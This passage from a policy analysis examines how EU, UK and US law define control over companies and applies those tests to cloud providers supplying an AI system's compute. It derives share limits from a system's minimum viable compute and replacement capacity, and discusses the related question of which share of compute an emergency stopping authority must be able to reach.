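The European Commission still lists the 2008 guidance among its *Mergers Notices and Guidelines*. In April 2026 it published draft guidelines on a different matter, how it judges whether a merger harms competition. These add a framework for minority stakes that do not give control, according to Jones Day's *The Draft Revised EU Merger Guidelines* (2026). The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, told reporters that "we don't change the regulation", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026). The legal test for prohibiting a merger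 also stays the same, according to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*. The Commission planned to finish the review in the last quarter of 2026. Even if it adopts the draft unchanged, buying a minority stake without control will not by itself bring a deal under EU merger review.

### Degrees of control in UK law

*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes three levels of control in British merger law. Someone with material influence over a company can materially affect its policy, which means its behaviour in the market, including its strategic direction. Someone with de facto control can determine that policy, and someone with a controlling interest has outright voting control.

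In EU law, a veto over strategic decisions is a form of control. But the CMA gives the use of veto rights as an example of mere influence, and reserves de facto control for those who can determine policy. If a body uses the word "control" without saying which meaning it intends, it will be unclear whether a veto, the most common kind of minority right, counts as control.

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was its largest investor, but had no right to appoint a director. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for compute. The inquiry took 15 months, from December 2023 to March 2025, and the terms of the partnership changed during that time. The CMA also acknowledges that there is no "bright line" between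 material influence and de facto control.

The CMA believed that Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019, but by the time it investigated, it was too late to review that step. British law normally sets a limit of four months from the completion of a merger or from when the important facts become known, whichever is later. A body should therefore have the power to test who controls a provider today, even if it missed the change of control.

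### Control over particular decisions

The definition of control that best fits compute providers comes from the US rules on foreign investment. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online eCFR as of August 2026, defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not anyone uses it. The ten matters it lists include closing or relocating facilities, transferring the principal assets, approving the operating budget and ending significant contracts. A cloud company would stop an AI system by taking one of these decisions, such as closing a data centre or cancelling the developer's contract.

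The rules come with worked examples, and in these the size of the stake matters little:

| Stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (general partner) | Sole authority over all important matters | Yes |
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Veto over important matters, including dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
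| 20% | Irrevocable promise to stay passive, with two minority protections | No |

A percentage test would be most likely to miss the 7% case. If the contract there were a provider's agreement to run an AI system, the investor could end that provider's supply of compute with a stake that would draw little attention in a merger review.

The surrounding rules concern only foreign investors, but the definition of control does not depend on the holder's nationality, so a body can adopt it unchanged. Applying it takes a lot of work, because someone has to read every side agreement. The definition also covers informal arrangements, which may not be written down. A body could reduce the work by listing only the three or four decisions that affect the AI system and requiring each provider to declare who can make or block them.

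### Votes, capital and scattered shareholders

A shareholder with less than half the votes can win every vote if enough of the other shareholders don't vote. Let *s* be the holder's share of all the votes, and *r* the fraction of the remaining votes that are cast. The holder outvotes everyone else combined if *s* > *r*(1 − *s*), which is the same as *s* > *r*/(1 + *r*). If half of the other votes are cast, the holder needs just over 33.3% of all the votes. If 40% are cast, it needs about 28.6%, and if 80% are cast, about 44.4%.

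This calculation assumes that everyone else votes against the holder, which rarely happens when thousands of people own small stakes. Suppose a holder has 5% and 950 others have 0.1% each. If everyone votes and the 950 decide by coin toss, the holder's side wins about 94% of the time. Real shareholders don't toss coins, and many of them follow the same advice, so this result isn't enough to treat a 5% holder as a controller. But it shows why a 30% stake gives much more power when a thousand small investors hold the rest than when one investor does.

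The European Commission uses attendance at past shareholder meetings to judge whether a minority shareholder is likely to have a stable majority of the votes. It also considers how widely the other shares are spread, and whether their owners have ties to the minority shareholder or a strategic interest of their own. It usually ignores options to buy more shares, unless a binding agreement means the shareholder will exercise them soon.

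Someone can also gain control of a provider without buying shares. The Commission gives the examples of an inheritance and another shareholder's exit. A share buyback can have the same effect. Suppose a holder has 32% of a provider, and owners of half the other shares usually vote. The provider then buys back and cancels 10% of its shares, all from other people. The holder now has 32/90, or 35.6%, which is above the 33.3% needed to outvote the others. A trigger that applies only when a holder buys shares would miss this change.

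An investor's share of the capital can also overstate their control, because companies may issue shares that carry no votes. Suppose a provider has 80 non-voting shares and 20 voting shares, all sold at the same price. An investor who buys the 80 has put up most of the money but can't elect any directors, while someone with 11 of the voting shares chooses the board. In EU law, a majority of the capital without a majority of the votes does not normally give control. The single share held by Anthropic's founders is an extreme example of voting power with little capital.

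Where different classes of share elect different numbers of directors, the body has to weight a holding in each class by the fraction of directors that class elects. A lawyer's letter to the FTC uses this method. One investor had 46.2% of a class that elected four fifths of the directors, so its voting stake was 46.2% × 4/5, or 36.96%. Another had 50% of the class that elected the remaining fifth, so its stake was 50% × 1/5, or 10%.

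### Percentage presumptions

A body that can't investigate every shareholder can presume control above some percentage and let the holder try to prove otherwise. USLegal's *Control of a Company Law and Legal Definition* quotes a US financial-privacy rule that presumes control above 25% of the voting shares and presumes its absence at or below 25%. The first presumption saves a great deal of work, but the second is risky for a body that wants continuity, because it would presume that a 7% holder who can end the provider's contracts has no control. The body could adopt the first presumption and make none about smaller stakes.

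Rules for other purposes use different thresholds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.902 Terms and definitions*, which applies to telecommunications, covers any company in which someone else holds at least 10% of the equity or votes. The arms-export rules in the eCFR's *§ 120.65 Foreign ownership and foreign control* set foreign ownership at more than 50% of the votes and define foreign control separately. A rule can use a lower threshold when its consequences are milder.

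France's limits on non-EU control of cloud providers are part of SecNumCloud, a security qualification that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards specifically to cloud services. Under version 3.2 of its requirements, from March 2022, no single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the provider's capital or votes, and together such shareholders may not hold more than 39%. Both limits include indirect holdings. These shareholders also may not have a veto under the provider's statutes or a contract, or the right to name most of its board.

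Two non-EU investors with 24% and 15% would therefore pass, while two with 20% each would fail, even if they were acting independently. This means ANSSI doesn't have to prove an agreement between them. Together, the limit for each holder, the limit for all of them and the ban on vetoes also cover several cases that the other tests miss, including an investor with 5% and a veto and one with 80% of the capital and no votes.

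Like the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the limits don't cover control concentrated among European owners. They are also hard for publicly traded companies to meet, since these companies can't choose who buys their shares and would have to keep tracing investors to their home countries. A body concerned with one AI system could keep the structure of the limits but apply them to another group, such as rival AI developers, instead of non-EU shareholders.

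### Chains of ownership

Shareholders are often companies with shareholders of their own, so the body should trace control through each company in the chain. Suppose a holder owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 55% of a provider, which supplies 30% of an AI system's compute. The holder can choose the holding company's board, and that board decides how to cast the company's 55% of the votes in the provider. The holder therefore controls the provider, and the body should attribute the full 30% of the compute to the holder. Multiplying the stakes would instead give the holder 33% of the provider (0.60 × 0.55) and, if the body multiplied again, 9.9% of the compute.

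Multiplying measures how much of the provider's profit reaches the holder. Tracing follows the chain of command, so it is the right method for both continuity and stoppability. Its weakness is that the result changes suddenly when a stake crosses the control threshold. If the holder's stake in the holding company falls from 60% to 40%, its share of the compute falls from 9.9% to 6.6% by multiplying, but from 30% to zero by tracing, unless the body finds that the 40% stake still gives control in practice.

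The US premerger rules treat a person as holding whatever is held by the entities that person controls. In one of their examples, a person has a right to half the profits of each of two partnerships, and each partnership has a right to a third of the profits of a new business. The person will receive only a third of the new business's profits (half of two thirds), but controls both partnerships. The rules therefore attribute the full two thirds to that person, who controls the new business as a result. In the FTC's *Control* (2024), staff applied the same principle to a parent whose three subsidiaries held 49%, 39% and 12% of a company, and found that the parent held 100%.

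The foreign-investment rules combine the methods. They treat a parent's stake as 100%, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 800.219 Parent* defines a parent as a holder of at least half the votes, profits or assets on dissolution. Below that level, the rules multiply the stakes. The eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* gives an example in which a government holds 75% of company B, which holds 51% of company A. B's stake counts as 100%, so the government's interest in A is 75%, although plain multiplication would give 38.25%. If B holds 49% of A, the government's interest falls to 36.75%. The rule's threshold for governments is 49%, so B selling 2% of A's shares would take the government from well above the threshold to well below it.

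Tracing a chain of ownership takes longer with every layer, and one unknown owner in the middle can leave it unclear who controls the provider. Ownership registers help only where they exist and are accurate.

### Holders acting together

Several small holders who vote as a block can control a provider that none of them controls alone. An example in US foreign-investment law is a company in which one American investor has 50% and five unrelated foreign investors have 10% each. The five control the company if they have an informal arrangement to vote together, but not otherwise. Since the shares are the same either way, the result depends on an arrangement that outsiders could hardly observe.

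The European Commission counts shareholders together if they have signed a voting agreement or put their shares into a joint holding company. Otherwise, it does so only "very exceptionally", for example when each contributes technology or supplies that the business can't do without. A shared wish to earn a return isn't enough. Three shareholders with a third of the shares each don't have joint control if a simple majority decides, because any two can outvote the other and the pairs may change from one decision to the next.

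The premerger rules are the most lenient toward groups of investors. The FTC's *Control of a Corporation (Board Appointment)* (2024) concerns five investors who shared the right to name three of a company's seven directors and whose consent was needed for several others. Staff confirmed that none of them controlled the company, because a right that one investor can't use without the others doesn't count toward control. Any group could apparently avoid meeting this test by sharing its appointment rights instead of dividing them among its members.

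US sanctions and export controls combine the ownership stakes of listed parties whether or not those parties coordinate. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) extends its restrictions on listed parties to companies in which those parties together own 50% or more. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copied this approach for exports in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed parties that own 30% and 20% of a foreign company and so reach the threshold together.

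Both rules depend on ownership rather than control. A company would not automatically fall under the export rule if a listed party held 45% of it and every seat on its board. That gap would be serious for a body worried about an AI system, because the party with the board seats is the one who could order a shutdown. The export rule can also add together the stakes of two owners who are enemies.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule is unchanged and will return after that date unless BIS acts again, and that existing sanctions requirements still apply. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) adds that BIS has not said whether it plans to modify the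 rule.

Even a purely arithmetical rule can be hard to apply. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* explains that an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. A body could place the same duty on providers, so that they would have to account for any unexplained shareholder.

For a single AI system, the body could automatically combine the stakes of holders who are controlled by the same person or state, or who have a voting agreement. It could presume that investors who financed their purchases jointly are cooperating, and let them rebut this. For everyone else, it should require evidence of cooperation, or it will wrongly treat ordinary pension funds as acting together.

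### Four owners of one data centre company

On 9 November 2026 the European Commission announced that Snowhawk LP, Ares Management Corporation, Data Realty Group and Australia's Macquarie Group could take joint control of Prime Data Centers LLC, a data centre infrastructure company (The Brussels Times, *EU clears data centre merger, citing limited impact on competition*, 2026). The Commission used its simplified procedure and expected little effect on competition in Europe.

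The Brussels Times gives neither their stakes nor their vetoes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has 25% of the votes, profits and assets, and can veto the budget and the appointment or dismissal of senior managers. The tests then give these answers:

| Test | Result for each investor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US premerger | No control | Prime is an LLC, and 25% of the profits or assets is less than half |
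| EU decisive influence | Joint control | Each can block strategic decisions |
| UK levels | Probably material influence | A veto doesn't let one investor determine policy |
| US foreign investment | Control, though the rules concern only foreign investors | The vetoes cover important matters |
| Presumption above 25% | Presumed not to control | The stake is exactly 25% |
| SecNumCloud limits | Over the limit, if based outside the EU | The stake exceeds 24%, and the investor has a veto |
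| Export-control 50% rule | No effect, even if the investor is listed | The rule covers only foreign companies, and Prime is a US company |

Several of these answers depend on small details of wording. A presumption that began at "25% or more" instead of "more than 25%" would apply to all four investors. Under the premerger test, no one would control the company, although nobody could run it without the consent of all four.

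Joint control can also cause a provider's share to be counted more than once. If Prime provided 20% of an AI system's compute, a body using the EU test would attribute the full 20% to each of its four joint controllers. That is correct when the body tests them one at a time, because each could block Prime's decisions. But adding the four results would count 20% of the compute as 80%.

Whether the body should count an investor who can only block decisions depends on its aim. For continuity, it should, because an investor who refuses to approve a budget can cut off a data centre's funding or extract concessions from the other owners. For stoppability, it should not, because such an investor cannot order a shutdown and may be able to obstruct one if it has a veto over closing facilities. The body should therefore record each holder's power to decide separately from its power to block.

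It should also require a new assessment whenever one of the joint owners changes. If Macquarie sold its stake to a rival AI developer, Prime would still have four owners with 25% each, so a rule that tracked only percentages would not detect the change. The European Commission would treat the sale as a new acquisition of joint control. In its guidance, the Commission gives a very similar example, in which a competitor replaces a financial investor, and notes that this may change the incentives of the whole business.

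## Setting how much of the system's compute one holder may control

A holder who controls one data centre company may have little power over an AI system that runs on several. To test power over the whole system, the body has to add up how much of the system's compute each holder controls, then set a limit on that total.

### Adding up a holder's providers

A holder's *controlled share*, *C*, is the sum of the provider shares of all the providers it controls, under the test of control the body has chosen. An alternative is a weighted sum, *W*, in which each provider share is multiplied by the fraction of that provider the holder owns.

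Suppose four invented providers, North, East, South and West, supply 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% of a system's compute. A holder buys 51% of North and 51% of South. Then:

*C* = 35% + 20% = 55%

*W* = 0.51 × 35% + 0.51 × 20% ≈ 28%

Under a 40% limit, the holder is far over by the first formula and well under by the second. The weighted sum can also rank holders in the wrong order. Someone who owns all of East has a weighted sum of 30%, higher than the first holder's 28%, but controls much less of the compute than the first holder does.

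The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, uses both methods to measure foreign ownership. Its *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020) multiplies equity stakes down a chain of companies, but for votes in corporations it treats any link of at least 50%, or any link that gives actual control, as 100%. Other voting stakes still count in proportion. A body setting a compute limit should not copy that feature, because a holder with 40% of South can't withdraw 40% of South's machines. It can withdraw all of them if it controls South and none otherwise.

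The weighted sum is still worth recording because it indicates how much of the loss from a shutdown the holder would bear. If North and South stopped serving the AI system, they would lose its business, and the holder would bear only 51% of that loss. A holder whose *C* is much larger than its *W* can threaten the developer largely at other owners' expense, so a wide gap between the two is a reason for more concern. In an extreme case, a founders' share like Anthropic's at a provider could give its owner control of all the compute while adding almost nothing to *W*.

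### The halting limit

An AI system keeps running if enough of its machines remain, and it may need far more than half of them. A holder with less than half could then shut the system down by withdrawing its machines. Many people would set the limit at 50% because a majority decides most votes, but that limit would not prevent such a shutdown.

The *minimum viable share*, *m*, is the smallest fraction of its present compute on which the system can still do its defined job. If a holder withdraws everything it controls, the fraction left is 1 − *C*. The system halts if this is less than *m*, which happens when

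*C* > 1 − *m*

With *m* = 70%, the limit is 30%. Someone who buys South and West, the two smallest providers, controls 35% and can halt the system with far less than a majority. North can halt it alone. East has exactly 30%, which is just too little to halt it.

Electricity regulators have used a test of this kind for years. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) applies two screens to companies that want to sell power at market prices. The first measures the seller's share of uncommitted capacity in each season, with a threshold of 20%. Under the second, a seller is "pivotal" if the region couldn't meet its peak demand without it. FERC presumes that a company failing either screen has market power, but lets it present evidence to the contrary. The pivotal test is equivalent to the halting limit, with peak demand in place of *m*.

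Basing the limit on peak demand matters for AI systems too, because a holder who wants to do damage can choose when to act. If a system needs 70% of its machines in the afternoon and 40% at night, one holder may control at most 30% of them, even though the system could lose 60% at night and keep running.

The limit also depends heavily on which job the body has in mind. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. If every machine could switch to serving, and spending matched capacity, *m* for that job would have been no more than 27%, and only a holder with at least about 73% of the compute could have halted it. On the 2025 figures the limit would have been 56%, so it would have risen by 17 points in a year without any change in ownership. Adding free users brings *m* to about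 34%. If the job includes training the next model on schedule, *m* is close to 100% and almost any provider can disrupt it.

The serving figures probably understate *m*. They are averages, not peaks, and Anthropic acknowledges that demand has exceeded its available compute. Some training machines are also unsuited to serving, although the daytime pauses in training that Albergotti described show that others can switch.

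### Replacement capacity

The developer may be able to find other machines before a withdrawal takes effect. Let *r* be the capacity it can replace in that time, as a fraction of present compute. After the withdrawal the system has 1 − *C* + *r*, so the holder can halt it only if

*C* > 1 − *m* + *r*

With *m* = 70% and *r* = 15%, the limit rises from 30% to 45%. The buyer of South and West can no longer halt the system, because the remaining 65% and the replacement 15% add up to 80%. The holder of North and South still can, because the remaining 45% and the replacement 15% add up to 60%, which is less than *m*.

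| Providers controlled | *C* | Can halt it, *r* = 0 | Can halt it, *r* = 15% | Can run it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 30% | No | No | No |
| North | 35% | Yes | No | No |
| South and West | 35% | Yes | No | No |
| East and West | 45% | Yes | No | No |
| North and South | 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| North, East and West | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A majority would be the right limit only if *m* − *r* happened to be 50%.

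Replacement machines count only if they are outside the holder's control, and the body must not count them twice. If it measures provider shares across all machines, the ones now used for training already lower *m*. If it measures shares of serving work alone, *m* is close to 100%, and the training machines that could take over serving belong in *r*. Either method works, but mixing them would make the body greatly overestimate the loss the system could survive.

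The size of *r* depends on how much warning the developer gets. The 90 days' notice in the SpaceX contracts is enough to find some capacity. The deal itself is evidence of this, since SpaceX's machines were due to come into use within about two months, over May and June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But Anthropic was lucky that a rival had a finished data centre to spare. Musk also claims a right to reclaim the compute, and there is no notice period in the claim as Fortune (2026) quotes it. The body should estimate *r* for the shortest time in which the holder could withdraw, including by breaking its contract.

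The figure is likely to be low. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) advises buyers of AI companies that they may not be able to replace lost capacity on comparable terms in a reasonable time. The firm adds that the scarcity of compute is temporary, so an estimate made in 2026 could be too low for 2029.

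A provider is also most likely to withdraw compute when that compute is hardest to replace. In The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk promises Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but says SpaceX might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight". Other providers would then be short of machines too, so a value of *r* averaged over good and bad years would be too optimistic.

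### Stopping a system and running it alone

A holder that can halt a system can't necessarily run it. To run the system without any other provider, a holder needs *C* to be at least *m*, which is 70% in the example. The holder of North and South can therefore stop the system but can't run it alone. If it could also secure the replacement 15% for itself, it would just reach 70%, but it would still need the weights, the software and people who know how to operate them.

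Stopping the system takes a smaller share of its compute than running it when *m* is above 50%, and a larger share when *m* is below 50%. If serving needed only 27% of the compute, a holder with 30% could run the service alone, while a holder with 70% could not stop it. A body worried about someone taking over the system, not just switching it off, would have to limit each holder to less than *m* as well as to 1 − *m* + *r*.

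For stoppability, the same formula gives the minimum share of compute the stopping authority must be able to reach, but with different values of *m* and *r*. Here *m* is the smallest share on which the system could still do serious harm, which may be a tiny part of what it needs to serve its customers. If 2% is enough, the authority must be able to reach more than 98% of the compute. If someone could also find another 2% elsewhere, the authority would have to reach more than 100%, so no amount of control over providers could guarantee a stop. A body should therefore never reuse the *m* from its continuity rule to decide how much compute an emergency authority needs to reach.

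### Concentration indices

Competition authorities often describe a whole market with one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. Morris (2021), in *Alternative Measures for FERC Price Tests*, gives the example of four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for which the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. The US Department of Justice adopted the index in 1982.

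The index for the four invented providers is 2,750 if each has a different owner. If one holder controls both North and South, the index should be 55² + 30² + 15², or 4,150. A body that still counted them separately would miss the increase. The Nicholas Institute at Duke University warns of this problem in US electricity data, where subsidiaries of one parent usually file separate returns, so the index can come out too low.

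Even a correct index can give the wrong answer about halting. Compare two systems that both have a halting limit of 30%:

- One has a provider with 45% and eleven others with 5% each. Its index is 2,300.
- The other has four providers with 25% each. Its index is 2,500.

The first system looks less concentrated, but a single provider can halt it, while no single provider can halt the second. FERC has affirmed 2,500 as a threshold in its own reviews. A body that allowed anything below that figure would approve the first system despite the danger of a shutdown by one provider, and would hesitate over the second even though it is safe from that danger.

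California's electricity crisis is a real example. Blumsack and Lave report in *Mitigating Market Power in Deregulated Electricity Markets* that the state's concentration index was 664 after deregulation, when US antitrust guidelines called a market concentrated above 1,800. They also checked, for each hour between June 2000 and June 2001, whether one or more firms were pivotal, meaning they owned more capacity than the grid had to spare. One firm was pivotal in 6% of hours, and a group of three in 39%. Electricity is an unusually hard case because supply must match demand every second and large-scale storage was too expensive. AI services are similar because nobody can store answers to questions that users haven't asked yet.

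Economists have proposed several alternatives. Borenstein, Bushnell and Knittel (1999), in *Market Power in Electricity Markets*, preferred simulating the market with data on individual power plants. Newbery (2009), in *Predicting Market Power in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, examined the residual supply index, which divides the supply available without one firm by total demand, and found it most useful for a single dominant supplier. In the notation used here, the index is (1 − *C* + *r*)/*m*, and a value below 1 means the holder can halt the system. With *m* = 70% and *r* = 15%, North scores 1.14, while the holder of North and South scores 0.86. The index also shows how far a holder is from being able to halt the system, which for North would take a gain of more than ten percentage points.

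A single-holder limit doesn't account for the possibility that several holders might withdraw together. When *r* = 15%, neither North nor West can halt the system alone, but together they can. The HHI is a rough indicator of this risk because it rises when a few large holders have most of the compute. A more informative measure is the smallest number of holders whose joint withdrawal would halt the system, which here is two.

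Tighter limits on each holder also make such groups less dangerous. When Blumsack and Lave recalculated the California figures with a cap of 2 gigawatts per owner, the share of hours in which three firms were pivotal fell from 39% to 8%. They warn that breaking up owners may sacrifice economies of scale, and AI developers would face the same loss if a low limit forced them to rent from many small providers.

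### Bands of duties

Bank regulators already combine a limit on single exposures with rules for the whole portfolio. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* explains that its general capital rules assume a bank has spread its lending so widely that no one borrower matters. It adds a separate limit because the sudden failure of one large borrower could sink the bank. The rules work in bands, measured against the bank's core capital:

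- Above 5%, the bank must check whether the borrower's finances are tied to those of other borrowers. If they are, it adds them together.
- From 10%, it must report the exposure to its supervisor.
- It may not exceed 25%, or 15% if both parties are among the largest global banks.

Duties that rise in steps suit AI systems for the reason given earlier: a mistaken demand for information does much less harm than a mistaken forced sale. The two halting limits also provide natural places for the steps. In the four-provider example, the bands might be:

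| Controlled share | Why the band starts there | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | A convenient reporting level | Register the holding and report changes |
| Above 30%, up to 45% | The holder could halt the system if replacement failed (1 − *m*) | Accept a long notice period, and let the developer rehearse a move |
| Above 45% | The holder could halt it despite replacement (1 − *m* + *r*) | Sell or give up control |

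The UK tried a firm percentage cap for telecoms networks. In January 2020 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised operators to take no more than 35% of certain equipment from a "high risk vendor" such as Huawei. The NCSC (2020) applied the cap to several measures, so an operator couldn't meet it by choosing the most convenient one. In a 5G access network, for example, the vendor's equipment could carry at most 35% of the traffic and serve at most 35% of the base station sites. The advice also excluded such equipment from the most sensitive parts of a network and allowed no more than one high-risk vendor in any network. A body that caps compute could likewise add a ban for functions that matter far more than their share of compute, such as the software that assigns work to the machines.

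The cap was meant as a compromise, because excluding a vendor entirely would have left operators with fewer suppliers. It was soon inadequate. In May the US tightened its sanctions on Huawei, and by July the NCSC was advising operators not to buy any newly affected 5G equipment. A percentage limit needs a procedure for changing it when a supplier becomes riskier, even if the supplier's share hasn't grown.

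Operators over the 35% cap had three years to reduce their share, while Basel requires banks to correct a breach rapidly. Some delay is fair for AI compute, since a holder can exceed the limit without buying anything. Suppose West leaves the market, which cuts the system's compute to 85% of what it was. North's share rises from 35% to about 41%. The job still needs the same amount of compute, so *m* rises from 70% to about 82% of what is left. If the developer can still find the same amount of replacement capacity, *r* becomes about 18%. The limit then falls from 45% to about 35%, which puts North over it. An immediate forced sale would penalize North for West's departure. But the danger is real, so the duty to give long notice should apply at once, even if the sale can wait.

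Whoever limits a holder's share of the compute must also keep the power to waive that limit, because a holder that can waive its own limit can exceed it whenever it chooses. For example, Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake in the company at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but that each investor can waive its own cap.

### Separate entry and exit levels

If a rule has a single threshold, small changes in a holder's share can switch it on and off repeatedly. For example, a 43% limit on any holder's share of Anthropic's minimum cloud commitments would have applied to Google in September 2026 but not in October, when Google's share fell to 42.5%.

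The body can prevent this by setting a lower level for leaving the band than for entering it. If a holder entered above 43% and left only below 40%, the rule would have applied to Google in September and stayed in force.

The gap has to be more than twice the measurement error. If each reading can be up to *e* points too high or too low, two readings of the same true share can differ by as much as 2*e*. A gap wider than that keeps the rule from switching on and off unless the true share has moved. With an error of up to 1.5 points, the gap has to be more than 3 points.

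This arrangement can treat two holders with the same share differently. A holder that has fallen from 44% to 41% still has the duties, while one that has risen from 38% to 41% doesn't. The body can limit this small unfairness by keeping the gap between the entry and exit levels narrow and requiring a holder to stay below the exit level for two quarters in a row before its duties end. The duties should start as soon as a holder crosses the entry limit, since it can do damage even if it stays above the limit for only a week.

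For stoppability, the two levels are reversed. If the authority must be able to reach 95% of the compute, the alarm should sound when its reach falls below 95% and end only when it recovers to, say, 97%.

### When *m* and *r* are uncertain

One objection is that the limit is only a guess, because nobody knows *m* or *r* precisely. An error in either does change the limit by the same amount. If *m* is ten points too low and *r* is ten points too high, the limit is twenty points too high.

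But a body that chooses a round number is still assuming a value for *m* − *r*, even if it hasn't thought about either quantity. If it chooses 50%, it is assuming that *m* − *r* is 50%, and if it chooses 35%, it is assuming 65%. The formula at least lets critics dispute the assumptions about *m* and *r* separately.

Both quantities are open to testing. The developer can take machines out of service in stages during a quiet period and note when the system stops doing its job, then scale the result up to peak demand. For *r*, it can collect binding offers from other providers and check how long its last few additions took to start work. These tests would give ranges, which the body can carry through to the limit:

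| | *r* = 5% | *r* = 15% | *r* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 60% | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| *m* = 70% | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| *m* = 80% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

The holder of North and South, with 55%, can halt the system in six of these nine cases. The buyer of South and West, with 35%, can halt it in only one. A holder below 25% can't halt it in any of them, and a holder above 65% can in all of them, so for many holders the body doesn't need to know *m* and *r* more precisely.

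FERC checks its results in a similar way. A company that fails one of FERC's screens can submit a fuller analysis covering ten combinations of season and demand, from an ordinary off-peak period to an extreme summer peak.

The nine cases aren't equally likely, so the body shouldn't just count them. A surge in demand for AI would raise *m* and lower *r* at the same time, which makes the bottom left corner of the table more likely than it looks. California's crisis likewise came from drought, high demand and fuel shortages occurring together.

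For cases in the middle, the rule can assign the burden of proof. Basel requires a bank to add together its exposures to two borrowers who seem to depend on each other, unless the bank can show its supervisor that one could find other partners or funding in time if the other failed. A body that wants continuity could similarly start with the highest plausible *m* and with *r* at zero, and raise the limit only when the developer or the holder produces test results or signed offers. A body that wants stoppability should start with a very low *m* and a high *r*, and make the authority prove that a dangerous system could not keep running elsewhere.

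## Control gained by contract, loan, licence or hiring

A body can add up a holder's providers only if it knows who controls each one, and a share register may not reveal this. The register would show no change if a data centre company defaulted on a loan secured on its chips, or lost its chip designers to a rival. Deals that shift power without an outright takeover are common in AI. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight transactions between AI companies and large technology firms that competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, nearly all of which fell outside merger law.

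Some of these deals give a company power over the developer instead of its providers. That company could stop an AI system through the developer, which can shut the system down on every provider's machines at once. The body should therefore also check who controls the developer, and treat anyone who does as able to shut down the system on all of its compute.

### Exclusive supply and rights of first refusal

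An exclusive supply contract requires a developer to get all its compute, or all of one kind, from a single provider. This lets the provider limit how fast the developer's AI system grows. If demand for the system doubles, the provider can deliver what it already owes and refuse to add more, and the developer can't buy the extra machines elsewhere. Cutting the developer off entirely is riskier for the provider, which would usually be in breach and could hardly hold the developer to its side of the contract.

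A right of first refusal is weaker. The developer may collect offers from other companies, but must let the holder of the right take the business on the same terms. Rivals may not bother to prepare an offer they expect to lose, and the holder learns something about the developer's plans from each offer. Waiting for the holder's answer can also take too long. If the holder has 60 days to answer and the developer needs replacement machines within 30, the replacement capacity *r* is zero, however many machines are on the market.

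The clause alone doesn't prove control, so the body should also look for requests for capacity that the provider refused or delayed, and for products or partnerships that the developer gave up as a result. Control begins on the first day the developer can't do without the provider's machines and isn't allowed to replace them. Under an exclusive contract, that is usually the day the developer finishes moving its work onto those machines, which may be months after the signing. A right of first refusal doesn't give control by itself, but it can be enough from the day it takes effect if its holder already supplies a large share of the compute.

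### Microsoft's hold on OpenAI

The CMA's March 2025 decision on Microsoft and OpenAI is an unusually detailed public account of power gained by contract. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. It examined three possible sources of power: Microsoft's investment and role in OpenAI's governance, its supply of compute, and its rights to OpenAI's technology.

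Microsoft's formal rights as an investor were modest, mostly the usual protections for its money. But internal documents showed that it had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's policy. That position weakened in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft itself, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from a group of banks.

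Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI through compute, having been its only supplier for years. On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced looser terms. It kept a right of first refusal over new capacity, but agreed that OpenAI could build more with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed Stargate, a planned venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX, which was to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for requests that other companies' software sends to OpenAI's models. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence. But it decided that Microsoft's power fell short of control, giving particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute.

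When the CMA made its decision, the new terms were six weeks old and Stargate was still a proposal, so OpenAI probably depended on Microsoft's machines to run ChatGPT almost as much as before. However, the CMA was asking whether Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy, and the freedom to sign with other suppliers affects a company's plans immediately. A body worried about a sudden cut-off should not treat the dependence as reduced until the new machines are working.

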